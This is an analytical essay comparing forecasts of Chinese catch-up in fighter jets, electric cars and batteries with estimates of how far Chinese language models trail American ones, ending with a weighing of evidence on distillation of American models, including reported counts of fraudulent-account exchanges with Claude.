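Two cases are little evidence, and the Chinese one rests partly on guesswork. Nobody outside the programme could test the J-20's radar or software, so Gilli and Gilli inferred that these were weak from China's trouble with engines and flight-control software. They also overstate the contrast with the past. They list Stalin's Soviet Union among the countries that copied easily, but Soviet engineers took about as long to copy the plutonium bomb and the B-29 as the Americans had taken to develop them. The hardest products were slow to copy even before they contained software, and the *Dreadnought* may have been unusually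 easy to copy.

The Gilli brothers write that China cannot catch up cheaply and quickly by copying, but that it is not destined to fail. When Gady (2019) interviewed them for The Diplomat, Mauro Gilli said the most common objection was that a government with enough political will can always succeed. He answered that experience takes a long time to build, however much a country spends. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, but its most advanced ones still exploded on the test stand.

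Lind (2024) treats their article as part of a sceptical view that a rival must be roughly equal to the leader to compete with it, which she disputes. She compared the great powers since 1820 and found that many were far behind the leader. The Soviet Union competed militarily for decades with at most about 44 per cent of American economic output. Her argument does not challenge the finding that China lags in fighters, but it disputes how much the lag matters. Production figures support her, since RUSI put J-20 production at about 120 a year in 2025, nearly three times the rate at which the US Air Force was buying stealth fighters. The United States still had many more in total, with 187 F-22s and 630 F-35s in May 2024 against perhaps 300 J-20s more recently, according to Asia Times.

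In *The Chinese Defense Economy's Long March from Imitation to Innovation*, Tai Ming Cheung (2011), a specialist on the Chinese defence industry, looked at the industry as a whole over several decades. He treated copying as a stage that China was already leaving, and he expected the country to join the top tier of military powers eventually. The Chinese government aimed to catch up by 2020. Cheung thought this was possible in a few areas, but that the industry as a whole would probably need another decade or more to produce radical innovations.

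Cheung and the Gillis disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The Gillis quote Cheung and two colleagues' judgement that Chinese engines were one or two generations behind and unlikely to narrow the gap soon. That forecast has held up fairly well. The Pentagon's 2024 report on Chinese forces found that China's drones were close to American standards but that its air force did not yet match America's, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Says Chinese Air Force Nipping at USAF's Heels*.

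Some of the Gillis' evidence became outdated sooner. In November 2018, three of the four J-20s at China's main air show flew with Russian engines, which the Gillis took as a sign that Chinese engines were unreliable. At the next show, in 2021, the J-20s flew with Chinese engines.

| Who and when | What the judgement rested on | Prediction or claim | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2011 | BYD's cars and finances at the time | BYD is not a competitor | BYD outsold Tesla in late 2023 | Underestimate, no date given |
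| Cheung, 2011 | Study of the whole defence industry | Level by 2020 in a few areas, the rest a decade or more later | Drones close by 2024, engines behind | None so far |
| *Harvard Business Review* authors, 2014 | Party control, easy profits from small improvements | China unlikely to lead in innovation | Ahead in batteries and rail, behind in engines | Underestimate in some industries |
| Biden, 2014 | No reason given | No innovative Chinese product | At least two already on sale | Underestimate, already false |
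| Gilli and Gilli, 2019 | Complexity, tacit knowledge, engine failures | No quick or cheap copying of US weapons | J-20 in mass production, engines shorter-lived | None on engines, unclear on the whole aircraft |

Only the Gillis' forecast is mainly about copying. The *Harvard Business Review* article was right that Chinese companies would concentrate on small improvements, but wrong that these would not put them in the lead. Toyota had taken the lead in much the same way.

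### What separates the industries

Japan's F-2 fighter suggests that the product matters as much as the country. In the 1980s and 1990s, when Japanese firms led the world in memory chips and factory methods, Japan built the F-2 from the American F-16 with American help. Gilli and Gilli quote an assessment that the F-2 was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much.

Making a jet engine depends heavily on unwritten knowledge. The turbine blades have to run for 30,000 hours without stretching, melting or cracking, as Aakash explains in *Why Jet Engines Aren't “Made In China”*. The blades of the first jet engines lasted tens of hours, and each later generation of alloys added elements to solve the problems of the one before. A slight impurity in the casting, or a cooling hole of the wrong width, can ruin a blade. The older car makers had most of their unwritten skill in petrol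 engines and gearboxes. An electric car has neither, so BYD did not have to catch up with them there.

Batteries also take a great deal of unwritten skill to make, but here the need for it protects Chinese firms, which soon acquired it. BYD had made batteries since 1995, before it made cars. Northvolt, a Swedish company that raised billions to build a European rival, went bankrupt in March 2025 after failing to produce enough good cells.

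The shorter a product's development cycle, the more often a follower can try again. Chinese companies develop a new electric car in about two years, while the F-22 and the J-20 each took about twenty. Jet engines are also slow to test, because a maker has to run one for thousands of hours to learn whether it lasts that long. At one point the Chinese engines in a copy of the Russian Su-27 fighter needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with every 400 hours for the original engines. Short cycles had hurt Soviet computer makers, who had to keep their machines compatible with IBM's software, but BYD does not have to make its cars compatible with Tesla's.

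Sales in a large home market fund all those attempts. Chinese wind turbine makers' share of domestic sales rose from 51 per cent in 2006 to 93 per cent in 2010, after the government required state-owned companies to buy 70 per cent of their components at home. China's high-speed rail network passed 50,000 kilometres at the end of 2025, more than the rest of the world combined. But a big market helps only if customers will accept an immature product. Drivers may accept a mediocre car because it is cheap, but airlines will not accept a mediocre engine. China is one of the largest markets for airliners, yet its own C919 flies on engines from a joint venture of GE and the French firm Safran.

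That makes China dependent on foreign suppliers. In 2025 the US government stopped sales of the C919's engines for several weeks during a trade dispute. ASML has never been allowed to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told a Dutch newspaper in December 2024 that the ban would keep China 10 to 15 years behind. The train makers, by contrast, competed to sell China their designs.

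Foreign governments tend to block the products that are hardest to make, so a comparison of five industries cannot show how much of a lag is due to the ban and how much to the difficulty. China's experience with fighter engines suggests that difficulty matters a lot. Russia sold China these engines for decades, and Chinese engineers could take them apart, but their own engines still wore out sooner.

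## Forecasts about Chinese language models, 2022 to 2026

Forecasts about Chinese language models can be checked quickly. Outsiders can test a new language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the day it comes out, whereas it can take years to learn how long a jet engine lasts. In 2023 and 2024, several well-informed people estimated that Chinese models were two or three years behind American ones. By January 2025 the lag was probably about eight months.

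### Forecasts from 2023 and 2024

In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023), Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that Chinese language models trailed foreign ones by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them the lag was at least two or three years. The article was a reply to American executives and officials who feared that regulating AI would let China take the lead.

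Their evidence about particular Chinese models was sound. In 2021 *Forbes* had celebrated WuDao 2.0, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, because it had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. (Parameters are the numbers inside a model that determine how it processes information.) WuDao had that many because it combined several models, and more parameters do not by themselves make a model better. Baidu, the Chinese search company, launched its rival to ChatGPT with prerecorded examples, and users found that it made mistakes in basic arithmetic. In a sample of Chinese models, 17 used chips from the American firm Nvidia and only three used Chinese chips.

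They then made a version of the imitation judgement, arguing that Chinese developers relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research published abroad, which could make it hard for them to lead. In their view, if progress slowed elsewhere, China's would probably slow too, as a cyclist in the leaders' slipstream slows when the leaders do. They also warned that Americans tend to overestimate rivals, citing the bomber gap and the missile gap.

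Ding had given a somewhat shorter lag in an interview that appeared the same month, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*. Going by release dates, he said Chinese labs had matched GPT-3 a year and a half to two years after OpenAI. He thought commercial targets led labs such as Alibaba's and Tencent's to invest in a type of model only after someone else had proved that it worked.

People inside the Chinese industry were no more optimistic. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said in early 2024 that China was at least two years behind. Fortune (2024) agreed that July, after visiting an AI conference in Shanghai, and argued that Chinese models were at a disadvantage because they had only the Chinese-language internet to train on.

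Epoch AI has since calculated that from 2023 on, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and never by more than 14. By that measure, the forecasts of two years or more overstated the lag by at least ten months. The true error may be smaller, because Chinese models tend to do better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar ones. The *Foreign Affairs* article's broader forecast, that China was not about to surge ahead, has been correct so far.

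The forecasters were judging Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and a research academy. The models that later surprised Americans came from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, both founded in 2023. Musk made a similar mistake when he judged BYD by the car it was then selling, but DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had barely started at the time of the forecasts.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering, and American companies had introduced the first ones only a few months earlier. R1 was also open-weight, meaning anyone could download the trained model. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, recalls that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares.

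In *On Kimi K3*, a post in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) looks back at the panic and estimates that DeepSeek was then about eight months behind, though it had matched some key features sooner. Commentators had compared the computing cost of one training run, about $6 million, with American companies' entire budgets. DeepSeek's app was free and showed users the model's reasoning, which few people had seen before. It also came out just before several new American models, and within two weeks it was clear that the Americans were still ahead.

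Mowshowitz likens the belief that China had caught up in AI to the missile gap. The comparison is fair in one respect, since people who had thought China was years behind now thought it was level, and they were wrong both times. But the missile gap rested on weapons that did not exist, whereas anyone could download R1 and try it.

### Counting the months

Analysts usually measure the lag as the time since an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. The time China will need to match today's best American model is a different number, and it has to be forecast.

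The backward measure usually gives a range, because companies release models every few months and their scores rarely match exactly. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmark tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 5 to 8.5 months behind.

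Epoch AI also reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It puts the average difference at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the four-month estimate looks low.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, uses a similar method. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held out, meaning the testers keep the questions from developers so that models cannot have trained on them. One consists of abstract puzzles, and in the other, PortBench, a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language.

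CAISI's statisticians treat each model as a student and each task as an exam question. They assume that a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)),

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. They then find the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of the five fields, and convert capability into a score on which 400 points means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

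The last step is to find an older American model that scored near 800. That was GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own report compared V4 with American models on tests DeepSeek had chosen, and on those tests V4 looked about as good as models only two months old.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. But outsiders cannot check PortBench, because it is secret.

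The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed models at hacking. Jack Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found that DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Clark co-founded Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, but the figures are AISI's.

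The lag also depended on the length of the task. On 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 performed most like a Claude model released 4.3 months earlier. In a simulated attack on a whole company network, it got only as far as a Claude model released almost seven months earlier.

### Why public rankings show smaller gaps

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on a public mathematics contest from 2024. On a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. The gap was wider on PortBench, where DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78, and on the abstract puzzles, where they scored 46 and 79.

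One explanation is that developers train on public tests, or on material very like them, and so raise their scores by more than they raise the model's general ability. Another is that the public tests have become too easy to tell good models apart. CAISI's results support the second explanation at least as much as the first, because DeepSeek V4 also did badly on a difficult hacking benchmark that is public, with 32 per cent against 71. (CAISI estimated the 32 per cent from a sample of the tasks.)

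The pattern was already visible in late 2025. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, scored 89.3 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, and GPT-5 scored 89.8. On one hacking benchmark, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40 per cent and GPT-5 scored 73.5.

Some rankings give the gap as a percentage, which is hard to convert into months. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 10 to 15 per cent on average over the previous year, 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June. DeepSeek V4 was also only 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the science questions, although CAISI put it about eight months behind overall.

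Other rankings depend on votes. The website Arena shows people two models' answers to the same request and asks which they prefer. According to Rogelberg (2026), Stanford University's annual AI Index found that the gap between American and Chinese models' Arena scores was shrinking. Voters can judge a short answer or a web page, but they cannot easily tell which model would do better on a job that takes hours.

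Rankings of public models also leave out models that companies hold back. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access to only a few companies, because the model was so good at hacking.

### Two readings of Kimi K3

Moonshot, a company with about 300 employees, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and Moonshot promised to release it as an open-weight model. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 in 30 of the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot published, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 and Claude Fable 5 in 12. Moonshot itself said that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall.

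Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, argued in his report "China has caught up in frontier AI" that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, which describes his report, puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* took the same view, noting that K3 ranked first in Arena's tests of web-page coding and cost 40 per cent less than Opus 4.8.

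Artificial Analysis, a company that combines benchmarks into an index, ranked K3 third in the world. By scaling01's calculation, K3 fell between Fable 5, then 37 days old, and Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On a preliminary ECI score, K3 fell between two OpenAI models from February and March, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

Much of the difference comes from what the two indices contain. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of short coding problems and tasks for AI agents. Its analysts chose the weights by hand, whereas Epoch AI's method accounts for each benchmark's difficulty and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. scaling01 considers the Artificial Analysis index a good guide to everyday usefulness and the ECI a better guide to general ability. Moonshot's own selection of benchmarks included no hacking tests and little mathematics.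 On FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

Mowshowitz thinks K3 was at least four months behind and most probably six. He points out that K3 was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced more than three months earlier, so the lag had to be more than a few weeks. He also notes that K3's preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Others estimated a slightly smaller lag, and the newsletter Interconnects suggested that the gap had shrunk from between six and nine months to between three and five.

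CAISI and AISI tested K3 together, but only on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack with 32 steps, in which K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, of 41 tasks, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. The testers found K3 "significantly below" the newest American models but did not estimate the lag in months. Some early users found K3 weaker at hacking than at other kinds of programming, so these tests may understate its general ability.

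K3 had nearly caught up with the American models that the public could buy, at least for everyday coding and writing. It was probably four to six months behind in general ability, still the shortest lag so far. The table compares these estimates with the earlier ones.

| Chinese model | Basis of the estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Mowshowitz | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | About 2 months |
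| DeepSeek V4 | CAISI's nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Z.ai's claim about coding | 2 months or less |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's narrow hacking tests | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | Preliminary ECI score | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 | Mowshowitz | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

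Estimates for autumn 2026 differ. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state-run newspaper, and its figure predates the models that American companies released in November. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing American export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

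### Forecasts made in 2026

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said that Chinese models were perhaps only "a matter of months" behind. The lags that CAISI, AISI and Epoch AI measured over the next six months support his estimate. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that analysts at the time expected limited access to advanced chips to widen the gap. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20 per cent chance of passing the American leaders within three to five years.

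By July, CAISI's estimate of the gap had fallen from eight months for DeepSeek V4 to six for GLM-5.2, and K3 was probably closer still. The analysts had said the gap could widen over time, so six months is not enough to refute them.

A week before Moonshot released Kimi K3, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, early testers thought K3 equal to Opus 4.8. It was still weaker than Fable 5 and Sol, so SemiAnalysis was right about the very best models, but wrong if its forecast is read to mean that Chinese models would not come close.

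Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027. K3 scored about 155.5 on the ECI, below Fable 5's score of about 160, although it had seemed to meet the forecast half a year early. scaling01's trend line has Chinese models reaching 161 in March 2027, which would make the analysts' date about right.

| Who and when | What the judgement rested on | Prediction or claim | Outcome | Error |
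|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, June 2023 | Chinese researchers' estimates, weak products | At least 2–3 years behind | Never more than 14 months behind from 2023 | Underestimate, 10 months or more |
| The same | Reliance on foreign research and chips, censorship | China not about to surge ahead | No Chinese model in the lead by July 2026 | None so far |
| Fortune, July 2024, agreeing with Tsai | Limited Chinese-language data | At least 2 years behind | About 8 months behind in January 2025 | Underestimate, 16 months or more |
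| Hassabis, January 2026 | Recent Chinese models | Months behind | 4–8 months behind from April to July | None |
| Analysts, January 2026 | Shortage of advanced chips | Gap could widen | Narrower by July 2026 | Underestimate so far |
| Lin, January 2026 | Gap in computing power | Under 20% chance of passing the US in 3–5 years | Due between 2029 and 2031 | Open |
| Fedasiuk, July 2026 | Kimi K3's place in public rankings | China has caught up | About 5 months behind on the ECI | Overestimate, about 5 months |
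| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chip controls, distillation crackdown | Up to 9 months behind | Not yet known | Open |

Fedasiuk's error depends on which index is the better measure. On the Artificial Analysis index it would be less than two months.

### Catching up and inventing

Hassabis also doubted that Chinese labs could lead. Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models* quotes him asking, "can they innovate something new beyond the frontier?" He thought they had shown they could catch up, but said they had produced nothing comparable to the transformer, the design Google researchers developed that underlies most language models. He blamed "mindset" more than a shortage of chips.

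The narrowing lag does not settle this claim about a ceiling, because a follower can get very close to a leader by following well. Epoch AI's data are consistent with the claim, since every frontier model (the most capable at its date) from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States.

However, the lack of a Chinese breakthrough as large as the transformer is weak evidence that Chinese labs will stay behind. OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field with models built on the transformer, though neither company invented it.

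In 2023 Ding proposed a more modest standard. He thought the important advance between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was InstructGPT, a method of using people's ratings to make a model's answers more helpful. He reviewed 26 language models and found nothing like it from a Chinese lab, though he warned that his review stopped in 2022 and might have missed something.

Chinese labs have since published methods of about that size. K3 uses two new designs, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, which change how information moves through long texts and between the model's layers. Moonshot says that these, together with better training methods and data, made K3 about two and a half times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into ability. Mowshowitz thinks much of K3's improvement came simply from its size.

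American researchers have also adopted a Chinese method, GRPO, which DeepSeek published in 2024. It trains a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question and reinforcing the better ones. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used it for an open-weight model in early 2025. The leading American companies publish little about how they train their models, so outsiders cannot tell how often they have borrowed from Chinese papers. But R1's popularity pushed them to follow DeepSeek in letting users read their models' reasoning.

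Chinese labs may also follow by choice. Mowshowitz, who says he has no inside information, thinks the Chinese government is deliberately letting American companies go first while it concentrates on efficiency and wide use. He considers this sensible for a country with less computing power. He thinks switching to leading would be difficult and expensive and take a while, even if American companies stopped. Lin also bases his low odds for a Chinese company on computing power. If he is right, more chips would improve Chinese labs' chances, whereas Hassabis's explanation implies that chips would make much less difference.

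## How much of Chinese AI progress comes from distillation

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in Dallas on 8 September 2026 that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). His argument that distillation will keep China behind works only if Chinese progress comes mainly from distillation, and if a model trained on another model's answers cannot become better than that model.

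On the same day, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency publicly accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, calling it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry instead credited "technological self-reliance".

### Learning from another model's answers

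A small project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2024 shows how distillation works. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. That gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. They then used the examples to further train Qwen2.5-72B, an existing Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters.

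In that last step, the student model receives a question and the beginning of o1's answer, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) If the student gives a low probability to the token that o1 actually wrote, the training program adjusts the student's parameters to raise it. For a question *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the program tries to reduce

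−[log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)],

which reaches zero only when the student is certain of every token the teacher wrote.

RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* explains that researchers originally used "distillation" for a more demanding method, in which the student learns all of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives "river" 70 per cent, "stream" 20 and "lake" 10, the student learns all three figures. Outsiders who query an American model do not get the full set of probabilities, so they train on the words alone.

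Before the project began, Qwen had learned its facts, languages and mathematics from far more text than the o1 answers contained. Those answers could mainly teach it a way of working, such as how to lay out a long solution. Distillation transfers selected skills like this well, but a small student model cannot store everything its teacher has learned. Epoch AI gives scores for DeepSeek's R1 and for four smaller Qwen models trained on R1's answers. The sizes below count only the parameters a model uses at one time.

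| Model | Parameters in use | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

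The smallest student model kept most of R1's score on MATH, the easier mathematics test. On the science questions, which each have four possible answers, it did little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Someone who tested it only on MATH would think that distillation had transferred nearly all of R1's ability.

Size is less of a limit for the leading Chinese models, which are very large. But Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do better on particular benchmarks than in general. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also acknowledged limits. He wrote in April 2026 that foreign distillers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models but could sell similar ones more cheaply.

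### From imitating style to imitating reasoning

In 2023 many researchers thought distillation could do much less than this. Gudibande and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident style but not its accuracy. Human raters thought they were about as good as ChatGPT, but on more targeted tests they had closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks like those in the training data.

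The 2023 paper seemed to support the ceiling claim, but it left open that better starting models or far more data could raise the ceiling. Developers soon had both. The well-known Alpaca training set from 2023 had about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, had about 10 billion. The content also changed, because students could now train on a reasoning model's written steps, which show how the teacher reached its answer.

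By 2026 some researchers thought distillation was becoming less important again, because developers were gaining more from reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training program reinforces the attempts that succeed. Because the model has to learn from its own attempts, another model's answers are a poor substitute.

Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra trains AI models, explains in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that reinforcement learning cannot start if a model never solves a problem, because there is nothing to reinforce. Distilled answers get it started. A company without them could let its model make many attempts and train it on the correct ones, but this takes more computing. DeepSeek showed in its paper on R1 that it could do without distilled answers entirely. It trained one version by reinforcement learning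 alone, which worked, though that version was less efficient to train and behaved slightly oddly.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert agrees that distillation now accounts for less of a model's final performance. He thinks it helps most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as advanced physics problems, and says the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert has built open-weight models at the Allen Institute for AI, partly with distilled data, and Millidge says that Zyphra distils too. Both therefore know the method firsthand and have a reason to dislike restrictions on it.

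The Washington think tank CNAS sees a larger role for American models in reinforcement learning. A computer can check a sum, but judging whether a program still works properly after being translated into another programming language may take a very capable model. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that Chinese developers can use American models as the judges. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way, though Lambert thinks the number of samples was too small to matter much.

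A distilled model can also outperform the model it learned from. In an earlier essay, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, was for a time better than its larger model, Opus. He attributes much of Sonnet's ability to distillation from versions of Opus. This example refutes Bessent's "never", but Anthropic had full access to both models, which a foreign rival would not have, and Lambert thinks a Chinese model is unlikely to pass the American leaders this way.

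### What the American companies counted

By April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published or circulated accusations of distillation. Toner (2026), who co-wrote the 2023 forecast that China was years behind, told a Senate committee that Anthropic's accusation was the most detailed. In February, OpenAI sent a congressional committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, according to Taipei Times (2026).

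Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

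Lambert assumed that each exchange produced 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The last column applies his assumption to each company.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion |

The totals for the last three companies are large. The Allen Institute used about 20 billion tokens for the corresponding stage of training Olmo 3, and Lambert thinks a set ten times larger would be reasonable. He therefore accepts that the data could have meaningfully improved a model. But developers often use many tokens to clean or refine a few good examples, so the totals overstate how much training data the companies ended up with.

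At Lambert's rates, DeepSeek got fewer tokens from Claude than the roughly 6.4 billion in the comparable data for R1, and he expected a negligible effect on its next model. CNAS argues that even a third of the first three companies' tokens would exceed the R1 data "by orders of magnitude". But a third would be roughly 8 to 21 times as much, which is about one order of magnitude, and the companies did not take equal shares.

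Moonshot made the most capable Chinese models of late 2025 and July 2026, even though MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges with Claude. This suggests that access to Claude doesn't explain which Chinese models were best. The comparison is rough, because the counts cover different periods and include only the activity that Anthropic detected, and the companies may have used other American models more.

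Anthropic concluded that Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It had an interest in that conclusion, because it competes with the companies it accused and has long supported controls on selling advanced chips to China. It wrote that people who did not know about distillation were wrongly taking Chinese progress as proof that the controls had failed.

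Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, but it is less clear that the accusations helped with that. In *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Jay Ritter, an expert on such sales, said investors would probably worry more about future profits if rivals could copy Claude so cheaply. Another analyst thought the copying would show Claude's value as the original. Whatever its motives, Anthropic could see its own traffic, so its counts are better evidence than its conclusion about what caused Chinese progress.

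The US agencies went further in September, naming six companies and accusing Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 because it came out too late. Fable 5 had been out for 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, and Epoch AI's illustrative figure for a training run is three months. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot collected Fable 5's answers but found little use for them in K3.

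CNAS, whose paper recommends ways to detect and deter distillation, also argues that skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation if it were not worthwhile. That is probably true, but a cheap shortcut can be worth taking without being the main cause of success. CNAS's other evidence includes a call from a Fudan University researcher for Chinese companies to "break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

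SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October, combines Anthropic's two disclosures into a total of more than 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts, so it does not confirm them independently. SCSP, a Washington group that wants the United States to keep its lead in technology, also warns that the gap's narrowing does not prove that distillation caused it.

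Its own chart gives some reason for doubt. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, China trailed by about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025 and about 9 in November 2025. The agencies say the distillation dates from "at least late 2024", so most of the period in which China caught up came before the activity they describe. However, "at least" allows for earlier distillation, and the gap on any single date depends on who has just released a model.

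### What Chinese documents show

Reuters found evidence on the Chinese side, independent of the American companies. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. For example, Alibaba researchers had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should share a programming task.

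Both of those projects trained smaller models. In official documents, the Chinese government likewise encourages distillation as a way to put cheap AI into factories, but does not tell companies to distil American models. The review is good evidence that the practice is common in China, but weaker evidence about what made the best Chinese models good.

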